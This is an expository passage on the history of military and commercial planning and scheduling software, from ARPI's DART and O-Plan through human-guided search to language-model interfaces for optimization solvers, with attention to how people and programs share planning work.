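The ARPA-Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative (ARPI) was a US programme of the 1990s that funded research on planning and scheduling software for military operations. It was named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, and Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State. The initiative had about $65 million for three phases, the last of which began in 1995.

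To move an army overseas, military staff have to coordinate ships, aircraft, ports and units that depend on one another. Some of this work is planning, and the rest is scheduling, which assigns times and resources to a known set of actions. ARPI funded research on both, but the armed forces found the scheduling tools easier to adopt.

Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, trace the initiative to DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The earlier programme tried to interest the armed services in AI by building applications for each of them, and ARPI also worked closely with military users. Its main partners were the Air Force and the US Transportation Command, which handled logistics for Operation Desert Shield, the 1990 build-up of forces in Saudi Arabia.

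To move research towards practical use, the initiative held "integrated feasibility demonstrations", in which researchers applied their programs to military problems. They could also use shared tools and data. Much of the real data was confidential, so some teams worked on Pacifica, a fictional island with realistic roads, airports and evacuation problems, which let them publish their findings.

### DART and the claim that it repaid AI research

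As Desert Shield began, Ted Kral, a program manager at the contractor BBN, proposed software to help military staff plan how to move people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. According to Hedberg (2002), his idea became DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. Fikes and Garvey call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI.

DART sped up the checking of transport plans. Suppose a staff's plan calls for 6,000 tonnes of equipment to arrive by air within ten days, but the available aircraft can deliver only 500 tonnes a day. The plan won't work, because only 5,000 tonnes would arrive by the deadline. The staff could send the remaining 1,000 tonnes by sea or accept a twelve-day delivery, but either change may affect other shipments, so they would have to check the plan again.

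With DART, staff routinely had a feasibility estimate for a deployment plan within hours, instead of after four days. Three rounds of revision would previously have meant twelve days of waiting for estimates.

Hedberg also reports the claim that made DART famous, that within a few months it paid back everything DARPA had invested in AI over 30 years. It comes from Victor Reis, DARPA's director, whose agency had an obvious interest in it. Fikes and Garvey write only of "significant savings" during the war that followed. For Reis to be right, the savings would have had to be very large, given the planned budget of Strategic Computing alone. Any estimate would also depend on what the staff would have done without DART, since missing deadlines, shipping more than they needed and working longer hours would each have had a different cost.

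Even a reliable estimate would be weak evidence for automatic planning. Fikes and Garvey describe DART as combining expert analysis routines with database software to evaluate plans that people had written. This makes it similar to a critiquing system. Hedberg calls it a scheduling application, so it may have worked out some timings, but it did not decide what an operation required.

### Expanding a goal in SOCAP

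SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, generated plans. SRI International, which was called the Stanford Research Institute when STRIPS began there, built SOCAP on a planner called SIPE-2. *Crisis action planning and replanning using SIPE-2* describes the planner as hierarchical, domain-independent and nonlinear. This means it starts with a broad goal and fills in detail level by level, isn't tied to military problems, and can leave steps unordered until their order matters.

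STRIPS had to find a sequence of actions by working back from missing facts. A hierarchical planner instead uses prewritten templates for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. It applies them repeatedly until people or equipment can carry out every remaining task directly. Researchers call the resulting structure a hierarchical task network.

In one SOCAP task, an army, a navy and an air force had crossed a protected border, and the planner had to deter each by a given date. The simplified example below expands the army part, with invented dates and steps.

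| Level of detail | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deter the opposing army by day 20 |
| First expansion | Choose a ground unit; deploy it to the border; have it in position by day 20 |
| Expansion of "deploy" | Move the unit to its home airfield; fly it to an airfield near the border; drive to the border |
| Expansion of "fly" | Assign aircraft; load; fly; unload |

Each expansion adds constraints that the planner can check. If reaching the home airfield takes two days, the airlift four and the drive three, the unit has to start moving by day 12. If the aircraft are busy until the end of day 15, the unit will arrive on day 22, two days late. The planner must then look for other aircraft, another unit or a template for moving the unit by sea. It can plan the naval deployment separately unless the two deployments compete for a resource such as space at a port.

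Templates make planning more efficient because the program doesn't have to rediscover what experienced staff already know. But a program with no template for moving a unit by rail will never propose rail, just as the delivery program never proposed the farm lane.

Choosing which part of a plan to expand next can also greatly affect search time. A team at the University of Edinburgh reran the SOCAP scenario with its own planner, O-Plan, in place of SIPE-2. Drabble, Tate and Dalton (1995) report in *O-Plan Project Evaluation Experiments and Results* that many of the available military units were similar, so the program wasted time exploring choices that hardly differed. When a user supplied a rule for selecting the next decision, without proposing any of the plan's steps, the search time fell from hours to seconds. The team used this finding to guide its work on mixed-initiative planning.

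### What passed between O-Plan's levels

The Edinburgh team had been developing O-Plan since 1984. *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling* (Tate, Drabble and Dalton, 1995) divides the work among three agents, which are separate parts of the system. One assigns the task, one plans and one handles execution. Requirements pass down from task assignment to planning to execution, and reports pass back up.

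The division matters most when something changes after a plan is under way. In one demonstration on Pacifica, trucks were collecting evacuees when the researchers introduced breakdowns. If an engine failed and time allowed, under the repaired plan a tow truck from the airport brought back the broken truck with the evacuees still aboard. If time was short, a helicopter or another truck collected the evacuees and the broken truck stayed behind. After a burst tyre, the driver changed the wheel and the plan allowed for a delay.

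All of these began with a report from execution. Changes could also come from above, as when the task assigner asked for an extra group of evacuees to be picked up and the planner had to fit them into a running plan. SRI worked on similar problems with Cypress, a framework for programs that carry out a plan, watch for important events and replan when the plan becomes obsolete. Wilkins and Myers (1996), in *Asynchronous Dynamic Replanning in a Multiagent Planning Architecture*, list military operations and fault diagnosis among Cypress's applications.

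Each O-Plan agent had an agenda of unresolved issues, such as a task with no vehicle. Routines called knowledge sources dealt with the issues one at a time, while other components checked the effects on time, resources and other constraints. A person could take the place of a routine, and Drabble and Tate (1995), in *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, include the user as a knowledge source named KS-USER. The user and the program therefore both added constraints to the same plan, which gave the program a straightforward way to check the consequences of the user's decisions.

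The Edinburgh team also connected O-Plan to EXPECT, a University of Southern California program that compared alternative plans. EXPECT displayed four candidate plans side by side, with rows for the airports and seaports each would use, the date by which forces would arrive, and the number of logistics personnel. A commander could see that one plan needed fewer people but took longer, then ask O-Plan for a better one. This suited users of planning systems, who, according to *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems*, generally ask for more than one plan that meets their requirements and prefer help with producing and managing the options.

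The O-Plan demonstrations tested whether the software could represent and solve such problems. They left out some practical complications, including fuel for the large transport aircraft, crew schedules and maintenance. They also did not test whether a military staff produced better plans with O-Plan than without it.

### Why full automation stopped being the aim

By 1996, many of the initiative's researchers were working on planning shared by people and programs. The artificial intelligence association AAAI, which published the initiative's results, listed nearly 40 papers, five of them with "mixed-initiative" in their titles (AAAI, 1996).

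One reason was that a classical planner needs a complete description of the situation before it starts, but a crisis staff has too much data and can't know in advance which parts will matter. The state of a bridge is irrelevant until somebody suggests a route across it. Ferguson and colleagues, who built the TRAINS-95 dialogue system under an ARPI contract, argued that people find out what is relevant while they develop the plan. People also work out their goals along the way, like the scientists planning a rover's day.

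Fikes and Garvey add that real planning problems had proved too complex for automation. They argue that even if full automation were possible, people might not trust the result unless they had seen and influenced how it was produced. Citing Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott among others, they define the alternative as a division of labour in which the computer searches large numbers of possibilities and people contribute where their guidance is valuable, such as in high-level decisions. A mixed-initiative system has to let this division change as the work proceeds.

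Better algorithms and faster computers can overcome the argument about complexity, but a program will still lack information about a bridge that nobody has reported or a preference that a commander hasn't expressed. The argument about trust is weaker because people may trust a plan more simply because they helped to make it. In the algorithm-aversion experiments, people were more willing to use a model when they could make slight adjustments. Letting people adjust a plan might also make them more willing to use it, without improving the plan.

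Dividing work by ability is also harder than the formula suggests. A person who makes the high-level decisions may need to know details that only the program has examined, such as whether a port can handle the ships. Woods had proposed that a person and an expert system should do better together than either could alone. In the 2005 workshop preface, the other Ferguson and colleagues set the same standard for mixed-initiative systems. Few of the initiative's projects directly tested whether their systems met it.

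### Conversation with TRAINS-95

The TRAINS-95 session described earlier shows what software must do to share a plan with a person. The program couldn't plan the journey from Atlanta to Syracuse alone because its builders had limited it to route segments of fewer than four hops. When it warned of construction on the route it had drawn with the manager's help, the manager replied, "Ok, let's go via Charleston and Buffalo instead".

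To act on that sentence, the program had to identify which route "instead" referred to, since the plan already contained one from Chicago to Detroit. It also had to recognise that the manager was correcting the plan rather than moving on to a new destination. It then had to add the new constraint to the existing route and find another that satisfied it, preferably with as few changes as possible. A conventional route finder handles only the search for a path, given the endpoints and constraints.

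TRAINS-95 drew a complete route early so that the manager would have something to criticise. Many planners of the time instead postponed each choice as long as possible to avoid having to undo it. Ferguson and colleagues called their approach "look then leap" and compared it to a committee that starts with a rough proposal to focus its discussion. The flight-planning experiment suggests a danger in this approach, because some pilots returned to the first complete route they saw even after considering another. TRAINS-95 may have been less prone to this problem because it pointed out delays on its own routes, though it could warn only about delays in its database.

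The builders tested the system on 16 undergraduates who had never used it and whose only training was a two-minute video. Each worked on five routing problems, speaking in some and typing in others. They completed the task in 73 of the 80 sessions. On average, they took 68 percent as long with speech as with the keyboard, and the routes were of similar quality, judged by travel time.

This result was impressive given that the speech system recognised only about 75 percent of words correctly. The builders had deliberately used an off-the-shelf recogniser trained on airline reservations, whose vocabulary included useless words such as "Riyadh" and "movie". A second program corrected likely mistakes, and the parser could work with fragments of a sentence. If the program still misunderstood, the manager could see the wrong route on the map and say so.

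The experiment compared two ways of talking to the same assistant. No group planned routes with only a map or with the strongest available route planner, so the experiment doesn't establish that planning with the assistant produced better routes. The builders described the problems as very simple and did not know whether the success rate would hold in a more complex setting.

The Rochester group continued this work in TRIPS. Allen and Ferguson (2002) describe a general problem-solving layer between the part of the system that manages communication and the part that reasons about plans. This layer lets a system treat "try another way" or "leave that for now" as a move in solving the problem, whether the task is an evacuation or a delivery. They argue that researchers should pay far more attention to the gap between what automated reasoners can do and what a human collaborator needs.

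### Steering a plan around trouble

Paul Cohen's research group studied a later stage, when people are already carrying out the plan. Oates and Cohen (1994) call their approach plan steering. A program monitors the plan as it is carried out, predicts situations in which goals will become unreachable or take too long, and proposes changes to avoid them.

Suppose an empty port can unload four ships a day, and six a day are due to arrive for the next five days. By the end of the fifth day, ten ships will be waiting, and the last will wait two and a half days. On the first morning, a harbour master looking at the present state of the port may see no reason to act. A program that projects the schedule forward can predict the queue and suggest sending two ships a day to another port. The harbour master may know that the cranes there are out of order and choose a different port.

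Oates and Cohen tested a program that maintained transport schedules. It used only limited knowledge of the domain and simple rules of thumb, yet significantly increased throughput, the amount of traffic the network could handle. In later experiments on managing transport networks, Cohen's group found that a person and a program working together steered the plan better than either did alone.

The TRAINS-95 evaluation lacked this kind of comparison, which meets the standard that Ferguson and colleagues later set for the field. The result contrasts with the 1999 control-task study, in which people performed worse when they and a computer jointly generated options. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. In plan steering, a schedule already exists, and the program can continuously monitor it for problems while the person considers particular changes. When both generate options,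 the person has to think up options and also evaluate the computer's. The steering result is therefore stronger evidence for sharing the maintenance of a transport plan than for writing one together from the start.

Cohen's group also built a mixed-initiative program for data analysis, but had trouble keeping the person and the program working towards the same goal and up to date on each other's progress. In a transport network, both at least have access to the ships' positions, but an analyst exploring a large dataset may change her mind about what is interesting without telling the program.

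### What the armed forces adopted

Fikes and Garvey write that scheduling produced the initiative's most directly deployable results. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's airlift organisation, adopted the Barrel Allocator, a Carnegie Mellon University program that assigned aircraft and crews to missions. The missions typically needed more aircraft and crews than were available, so a fully automatic scheduler could not satisfy every requirement.

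If twelve missions need aircraft on a day when only ten are free, the program has to leave out two. A human scheduler may know that one cargo can wait until tomorrow and that another mission's departure time was only a preference. She can relax those constraints, see how the schedule changes, and try something else if a more urgent mission is delayed. Fikes and Garvey believe that such exploration also helped users understand the program's capabilities and trust its decisions. The airlift scheduler could relax constraints as well as add them, whereas the truck driver could only tell the program to avoid a road.

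The Air Campaign Planning Tool left even more of the plan to people. It guided them through the steps required by new Air Force doctrine, made sure each step served a specific objective and highlighted missing parts. The Air Force used it in major exercises in Korea and Europe, and to plan missions that enforced no-fly zones after the Gulf War.

A related DARPA programme, Active Templates, started in 1996 and produced SOFTools for small special-operations units. Users arranged a mission along a timeline, combined it with other teams' plans and removed conflicts. According to Fikes and Garvey, studies found that the tools cut planning time by three-quarters, leaving more time for rehearsal and important decisions. Units used SOFTools for several years. A team that spends the saved time rehearsing may carry out the mission better, even if its plan has not improved.

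More ambitious successors had trouble getting into service. DARPA's Joint Forces Air Component Commander programme, also from 1996, aimed to cut the response time for a new mission requirement from days to hours or minutes. Demonstrations suggested that this was feasible, but using the results would have meant modifying or replacing existing military systems. Because of the cost and risk, little more than improved versions of the Barrel Allocator and the Air Campaign Planning Tool went into use. JAGUAR, a programme begun in 2003 to assemble plans automatically from fragments of earlier ones, never entered Air Force operations because it did not match existing systems, though later programmes reused its way of representing plans.

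CONFIG's sales representatives had faced a smaller version of this problem when the program did not fit their quotation system. Military adoption depended on whole networks of equipment and procedures, so even a staff that liked a new planner could not simply start using it. Outside the military, NASA applied hierarchical planning to several space missions, including work on autonomous spacecraft and rovers.

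Fikes and Garvey wrote their history to highlight DARPA's contributions, and they report mostly on these tools' use or speed. The record provides stronger evidence that military staff could work with scheduling and plan-writing tools than that the tools improved the resulting operations.

### From PASSAT to RADAR

In PASSAT, SRI kept the templates of hierarchical planning but gave the user more control over them. *PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) describes how a user writing a plan can select templates that record standard operating procedures and past cases. In SOCAP, the planner itself used its templates to expand the goal.

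A PASSAT user can also sketch an outline of a plan, and the program helps complete it by detecting problems and proposing fixes. For an evacuation, she might enter "collect the families by helicopter" and "fly them out from the northern airport" without saying how the families will reach the airport. The program can point out the gap and suggest a way to fill it. She can also give general advice, such as avoiding night flights, which the program helps to enforce. It keeps a list of unfinished planning tasks and missing information. Myers and colleagues intended PASSAT for problems where designers can write down a core of planning knowledge but users still need considerable control.

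RADAR, the fire chief's planning tool from Arizona State University, also leaves the user in charge of the plan and lets her correct the program's model when it differs from hers. In one example, the program's model requires the user to alert a station's fire chief before sending out rescuers or large engines. The user's model has no such rule, so the suggested plan seems to her to contain unnecessary steps. When she asks for an explanation, RADAR shows her how the two models differ. She accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and the program makes a new plan from the corrected model.

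MYCIN's explanations showed physicians the rules behind a conclusion. Here the user can also reject a rule and see the plan change. But the exchange begins with rules the program already has, so it is better suited to removing a mistaken rule than to adding a road that nobody has entered into the program.

Grover and colleagues could not easily recruit fire chiefs for an experiment, so they tested these kinds of help in iPass, the sister tool for planning a graduate degree. They ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Validation identified a step that broke the rules, such as taking an advanced course before its prerequisite, and explained why. Suggestions completed a partial plan. One group had neither, two groups had one each, and the fourth had both. Every group could check whether a finished plan was valid, but got only a yes or no.

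The study used data from 56 students in groups of 13 to 15. Each student drew up two plans for different imaginary students and had 20 minutes for each. Only the group with both validation and suggestions was significantly faster than the group with neither. Grover and colleagues concluded that the tools were necessary in combination, but a study with groups this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either one alone.

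Students with access to suggestions asked for them about four times on average while making their first plan, then deleted many of the suggested actions. A valid set of courses might still include subjects they didn't want to study. Even so, half of the students in each group with suggestions said they were happy with their final plan, the highest share in the study. A complete but flawed plan seems to have been a useful starting point, much as the TRAINS-95 builders expected. Satisfaction may also reflect relief at having a valid plan, since many students without either kind of help never produced one.

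Few students asked for explanations. Those with only suggestions used the explanation feature 0.14 times on average, and those with both kinds of help used it 0.91 times. The physicians surveyed in 1981 had put explanation first, but a student who dislikes a suggested course can delete it without learning why the program chose it. A fire chief who doubts a suggested evacuation route would have more reason to ask for an explanation.

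Validation may also have taught the students the rules. Planning time fell most between the first and second plans in the two groups that had validation, although the evidence was weak for the group that had validation alone. Students who had already made a real degree plan had no significant advantage. The rules in iPass differed from the university's, so these students may have had to unlearn some of the rules they knew.

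In their written comments, students tended to prefer validation to suggestions because it identified the specific error holding them up, though the difference was not statistically significant. Once the program had made it easy to produce a valid plan, students who had both features began to care about the plan's quality, and they mostly asked for suggestions that took account of their personal preferences.

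## Human-guided search in routing and scheduling

Delivery dispatchers, like the students who used iPass, want more than a valid plan. Hundreds of routes may be valid, and optimization software searches them for the one with the best score under a stated objective, such as the shortest total distance. But dispatchers also know things that the objective omits, such as which customer complained last week.

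In interactive optimization, a person guides the search or changes the problem while the program computes. Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009), in *Human-guided search*, give the familiar reasons for involving people: people know things that the program's model leaves out, and they can more easily justify and repair a plan they helped to make. The paper adds that people are good at some of the search itself. A dispatcher looking at a map may see at a glance where the search has got stuck.

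### Little's models for managers

John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, had complained long before that optimization models went unused. His 1970 paper *Models and Managers* opened with the sentence "The big problem with management science models is that managers practically never use them."

Little proposed a "decision calculus", a set of model-based procedures that process data and a manager's judgments to help with a decision. He wanted the model to be simple to understand, robust (hard to get absurd answers from), easy to control, adaptable to new information, complete on the important issues and easy to communicate with. His main example was a program that helped product managers set advertising budgets.

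Completeness was the most radical of these requirements. Many model builders of the time left out the effect of advertising on sales if nobody had measured it. Little preferred to ask the manager for an estimate, since leaving out an important effect amounts to assuming it is zero.

Research on whether such estimates help gave mixed results. Little's 2004 retrospective, *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, cites two field experiments and one laboratory study in which models with judgmental inputs improved decisions. In two other sets of laboratory experiments, people made worse decisions on average with such a model. A manager who badly misjudges the effect of advertising can enter that estimate into the model and get a budget that looks precise but reflects the same error.

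### How a search gets stuck

Suppose the delivery truck may drive at most 30 km before returning to the depot. Customers A, B and C are 13, 14 and 15 km away along a road to the east, and each is waiting for four packages. D, E and F are 8, 9 and 10 km away along a road to the west, and each is waiting for five. The aim is to deliver as many packages as possible.

Serving A, B and C takes exactly 30 km and delivers 12 packages. Serving D, E and F takes 20 km and delivers 15. The truck can't serve customers on both sides, because even A and D together would need 42 km.

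Local search starts with a complete solution and repeatedly makes small changes, called moves, that improve it. Here a move adds or removes one customer. If the search starts with the eastern route, removing any customer loses four packages and adding another breaks the distance limit. The search stops at 12 packages, a local optimum, although a better route exists.

A search that tries combinations of moves won't find an improvement until it changes all six customers at once. A computer can instantly check all 64 possible selections from six customers, but with 300 customers there are more than 960 billion ways to choose which six to change.

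Tabu search avoids some of this work by making the best available move even when it lowers the score. The program temporarily forbids certain "tabu" changes so that the search doesn't immediately undo that move. The table shows what happens if a customer who has just been added or removed can't be removed or added back for the next one or two moves.

| Move | Off limits for one move | Off limits for two moves |
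|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C: 12 packages | A, B, C: 12 packages |
| 1 | Remove A: 8 | Remove A: 8 |
| 2 | Remove B: 4 | Remove B: 4 |
| 3 | Put A back: 8 | Remove C: 0 |
| 4 | Put B back: 12 | Add D: 5 |
| 5 | Remove a customer again: 8 | Add E: 10 |
| 6 | Continue in the same loop | Add F: 15 |

The search keeps repeating the same plans with the shorter memory, but with the longer one it passes through a plan with an empty route and finds the best plan. On a larger map, a longer memory may not be enough. After removing one distant customer, the program can often add another from the same area, which scores better than removing the rest of the customers there. It may therefore keep rearranging the eastern stops without ever trying the west.

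### Guiding the search by hand

Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Massachusetts built Human-Guided Search, or HuGS, to let people intervene in a search. The program always displays one current solution, such as a set of routes on a map. The user can change it directly, start a search from it, or go back to an earlier solution.

Users control where the program searches by giving each element of the problem, such as a customer, a high, medium or low "mobility". The program can move high-mobility elements directly. It can move medium-mobility elements only as a side effect of moving something else, and it can't move low-mobility elements at all. The screen shows the three levels in different colours.

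The dispatcher with six customers might notice that the eastern stops use up the whole distance. She removes all three at once, gives them low mobility so that the program can't put them back, and starts a search. The program now has eight selections to consider instead of 64, and it adds D, E and F. If the result had been worse, she could have restored the eastern route.

Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), in *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, recommend this tactic of removing a distant cluster. They also describe a more general pattern, in which the user makes several changes that temporarily worsen the score and then restarts the search. Most such attempts fail, but a series of them often leads to a new best solution. An efficient user plans the next attempt while the computer works on the current one.

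During a search, the screen shows the best score so far and how many seconds ago the program found it. The user can stop the search at any time. While learning, she can also watch it one move at a time, and the program marks the elements it has temporarily put off limits with the same mobility colours that she uses.

The researchers gave up some conventional tuning controls to make the program understandable. Tabu programs often add a bonus to moves that explore new areas, and users set the bonus with a numerical weight. People had trouble understanding that weight, so the researchers replaced it with a minimum level of variety the search must maintain, which trainees found easy to understand.

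### What ten minutes of guidance was worth

In 2000, Anderson and colleagues tested an early version that used only a simple exhaustive search. They applied it to a harder delivery problem, with several trucks, limited loads and times at which each customer could receive goods. After 90 minutes of computing and another 90 minutes of human guidance, the solutions needed an average of 11.88 trucks. The program alone needed 12.06 after 20 hours, or about one more truck in every five or six problems. According to Klau and colleagues, the guided result matched the best that any single algorithm had achieved by 1999, though the best known solutions from all methods averaged 11.5 trucks.

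The 2002 study used tabu search and compared guided and unguided runs on two problems, Delivery and Crossing. Delivery was the six-customer example scaled up to 300 customers. Crossing involved rearranging the points of a diagram so that fewer of its lines crossed. Seven students from selective universities took part, four on each problem, after two to four hours of training. They did 80 ten-minute trials, half with tabu search and half with the simpler exhaustive search.

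On average, the unguided tabu program took 61 minutes on Delivery and 79 minutes on Crossing to match a ten-minute guided tabu session. The researchers therefore equate ten minutes of guidance with about 70 minutes of computing. The counts from the 20 guided tabu trials on each problem give more detail.

| Time given to the unguided program | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Crossing: guided result better / worse / tied |
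|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

Guidance clearly helped when guided and unguided search each had ten minutes. But on Delivery, the unguided program had overtaken half of the guided results within 20 minutes, so the 61-minute average depends heavily on a few trials in which it took much longer to catch up. The advantage of guidance lasted longer on Crossing, where nine of the 20 guided results were still ahead after two and a half hours. However, when guided search lost on Crossing, it usually lost by more than it had won by elsewhere.

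Klau and colleagues say they wanted to show that some people can guide a search, not that most can. Some of their students consistently did better than others. The unguided tabu program was also not the strongest automatic competitor on Crossing. In a separate comparison, a set of standard diagram-drawing methods left an average of 36.63 crossings, against 37.9 for unguided tabu search at its best setting after five minutes.

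A second experiment tested whether experienced users could improve solutions that a computer had already spent five hours producing. The users, who included some of the researchers, had half an hour for each solution. On Delivery and on a factory scheduling problem, they improved the solutions slightly more than ten further hours of unguided search did. The average factory schedule fell from 958 time units to 952 with guidance and to 954 without it. On Crossing, the ten hours of unguided search did slightly better, because it found a much better solution in one case.

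People did especially well at packing rectangles into a strip of fixed width, where the aim is to make the packing as short as possible. The team first ran an automatic method for two hours on each of 15 test problems. Users then had to get one percentage point closer to the known optimum than the automatic method had. They succeeded every time, taking about 15 minutes on average and never more than 30. They could recognise a well-packed area, freeze it and have the program rework the rest. They also made repairs in several steps, often producing packings that the automatic method could not have reached from any ordering of the rectangles. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because the users had a target score to aim at.

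### Where guidance added little

Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, separated the user's work into three tasks. All three participants had at least eight hours' experience with the routing program. Each task used real solutions to standard test problems with 100 customers.

In one task, three participants set the mobilities and let the program search for up to two minutes. For the first 30 to 40 seconds, all three got better results than an unfocused search. After two minutes, only one still did. The narrower search had led the program to good improvements sooner, but the unfocused search was catching up and could reach improvements that the participants had excluded.

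In another task, participants tried to identify individual customers whose reassignment would improve the routes. They were right 15.8, 19.1 and 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for random choice. They found the task frustrating, and one called it "brutal". Part of the difficulty was that the map showed where customers were but made it hard to judge the effects of their delivery times.

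Users were much better at deciding when to stop a search. On average, they stopped just before one minute and got 74 to 81 percent of the improvement available in two minutes. Stopping every search at exactly 60 seconds would have got 68 percent. In a long session, the user can spend the saved time on another part of the problem.

How well people can guide a search also depends on the problem. Users found it hard to guide the search in a simplified protein-folding problem, perhaps because the geometry was unintuitive, although one of the researchers managed in under an hour to improve a result that had taken five hours. While trying to make manual changes less tedious, the team developed a new type of move, in which shifting one part of the chain pulls its neighbours along. With this move, the automatic search found better solutions than any published for the three longest test problems.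 On one of them, it beat a score that other researchers had believed optimal.

In that case, people improved the algorithm and then didn't need to guide it. Scott and colleagues acknowledged that computers might one day automate whatever strategies their participants were using.

Faster computers probably weaken the original comparison as well. The 2002 experiments ran unoptimized code on a 1,000 MHz machine. A system 50 times faster would finish 70 minutes of that computing in 84 seconds, while the dispatcher was still studying the map. Her guided searches would also run faster, so she might try more of them, but she wouldn't think of them 50 times as quickly. Klau and colleagues left open whether guidance becomes more or less valuable as algorithms speed up.

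In the packing tests, the team let the automatic method rotate rectangles, which improved its solutions on ten of the problems from about 4.2 to 2.75 percent above the optimum. Users could still get another percentage point closer, but it took them 23 minutes on average, compared with about 14 before the change. This is limited evidence that people can still help when the automatic method improves, though more slowly. They could not improve on the stated score of a modern solver that already finds the optimum.

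### Steering the search or correcting the problem

Suppose customer B is a clinic that needs its packages today. The 15-package western route is then unacceptable, and the best plan is the 12-package eastern route, which serves A, B and C. Speeding up a search that maximizes the number of packages would not help, because it would still return the western route.

*Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization* (Zhang, Pazour and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2015 taxonomy by Meignan and colleagues that captures this difference. In search-oriented interaction, the person helps the program find a better solution to a fixed problem, for example by removing the eastern cluster to escape a local optimum. In problem-oriented interaction, the person supplies knowledge that the problem statement lacks, for example by telling the program about the clinic.

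Zhang and colleagues divide problem-oriented work between two roles. An adjuster changes values in the existing model. For example, the dispatcher could count the clinic's four packages as eight, which would give the eastern route the highest score, 16. An enricher changes the structure of the model, for example by adding a rule that the truck must visit B. The rule is safer because the adjustment would no longer put the eastern route first if the western customers ordered one or two more packages.

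The dispatcher could also keep B on the eastern route by setting its mobility to low. This would give the right plan today, but she would be using a search control to make up for a missing rule. If the clinic had the same need every Tuesday, she would have to remember to change the setting each week.

Of the 28 papers on problem-oriented methods that Zhang and colleagues classified, 21 treated the person only as an adjuster. Most used questions about preferences between competing goals, such as cost and speed, and all 28 used the same type of question every time. A dispatcher who is only asked how much she values speed over fuel has no way to tell the program about the clinic. The count excludes systems without a mathematical formulation, so it may understate how often planners can add rules in practice. Still, it suggests that researchers have concentrated on the human knowledge that is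 easiest to quantify.

### What overrides reveal in shops and warehouses

Marshall Fisher, who built logistics and scheduling models for companies, told Little that most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated black-box optimizers. The managers were responsible for the results and wouldn't carry out recommendations they didn't understand. When a manager was closely involved, a simple, transparent model worked better every time.

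By contrast, the automatic systems he had worked on needed very accurate models and powerful algorithms, but after a validation phase they could run without human involvement. They included routing programs that ran overnight to schedule the previous day's orders, and inventory programs that set reorder points for millions of products in individual shops. Some users of the simpler tools also got tired of looking after them and came to understand their own requirements well enough to automate the decision. These are one expert's recollections, but they suggest that a period of human control can help a company find out what its model is missing.

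Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) found a similar use for overrides in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets where managers could change the orders that software suggested. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software accounted for stock but ignored the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the workload more evenly than the managers had, with similar amounts of stock.

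*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomized field experiment at warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. An algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which slowed packing.

The researchers identified two kinds of departure. In some cases, a worker had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In others, the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly, or the worker was unwilling to try. For example, a computer may find an arrangement that fills 98 percent of a box, but a worker with a queue of orders will use a bigger box.

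Their new algorithm used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed its instructions for those packages in advance. Among these packages, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

The drop in overrides alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because an algorithm can reduce disagreement by recommending what people would have done anyway. The time saved is a better measure, although larger boxes also use more cardboard and van space. The two causes also need different fixes. Someone should correct the data if workers know that a coat can be folded smaller than its listed dimensions, but the algorithm should give simpler instructions if workers can't fit the items together quickly enough. A predictor trained only on what workers did could miss this distinction.

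Psychological experiments on algorithm aversion measure how people respond to a program's advice, but these field studies also measured what the advice left out. In the supermarkets and warehouses, people who seemed to disobey the advice were sometimes acting on what they knew about the job.

### Revising the model in plain language

Overrides reveal what the program is missing only after people have rejected many plans. A dispatcher could instead tell the program about the clinic, but someone would have to translate her sentence into mathematics. Researchers have recently used language models for this translation.

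Li, Mellou and colleagues at Microsoft described OptiGuide, an early system combining a language model with a solver, in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023). A planner asks what would happen if, for example, a factory had to use a different supplier. The language model writes code that changes the optimization problem, a conventional solver finds the new best plan, and the language model explains the result. Because the solver finds the plan, it can still guarantee that the plan satisfies every constraint in the revised problem.

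OptiChat, which Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues presented in *OptiChat: Bridging Optimization Models and Practitioners with Large Language Models* (2025), handles a wider range of questions. It is meant for people who use an optimization model but didn't build it. They can ask what the model contains, why no plan satisfies all the constraints, how sensitive the result is to a particular number, or what effect a change would have. To limit invented answers, the system gives the language model prepared functions for common analyses and generates code for other questions.

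With such a system, the dispatcher could act as an enricher without learning to write constraints. She could type that the clinic needs its delivery today. The language model would add a rule requiring a visit to B, and the solver would return the eastern route with 12 packages. It could also report that the rule reduces the total by three packages, so she could decide whether to ask the clinic to wait.

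The solver checks that the plan follows the rule, but it can't check whether the rule matches what the dispatcher meant. If the language model mistakenly required a visit to C, the solver would still return the same route that day, because the best plan that serves any one of the eastern customers serves all three, and nothing on the map would look wrong. The error might surface weeks later, when the truck drove 30 km to visit C even though C had ordered nothing. A system can reduce this risk by restating each new rule in plain words and asking the user to confirm it, but it has to generate the restatement from the rule the solver will use rather than from the original request.

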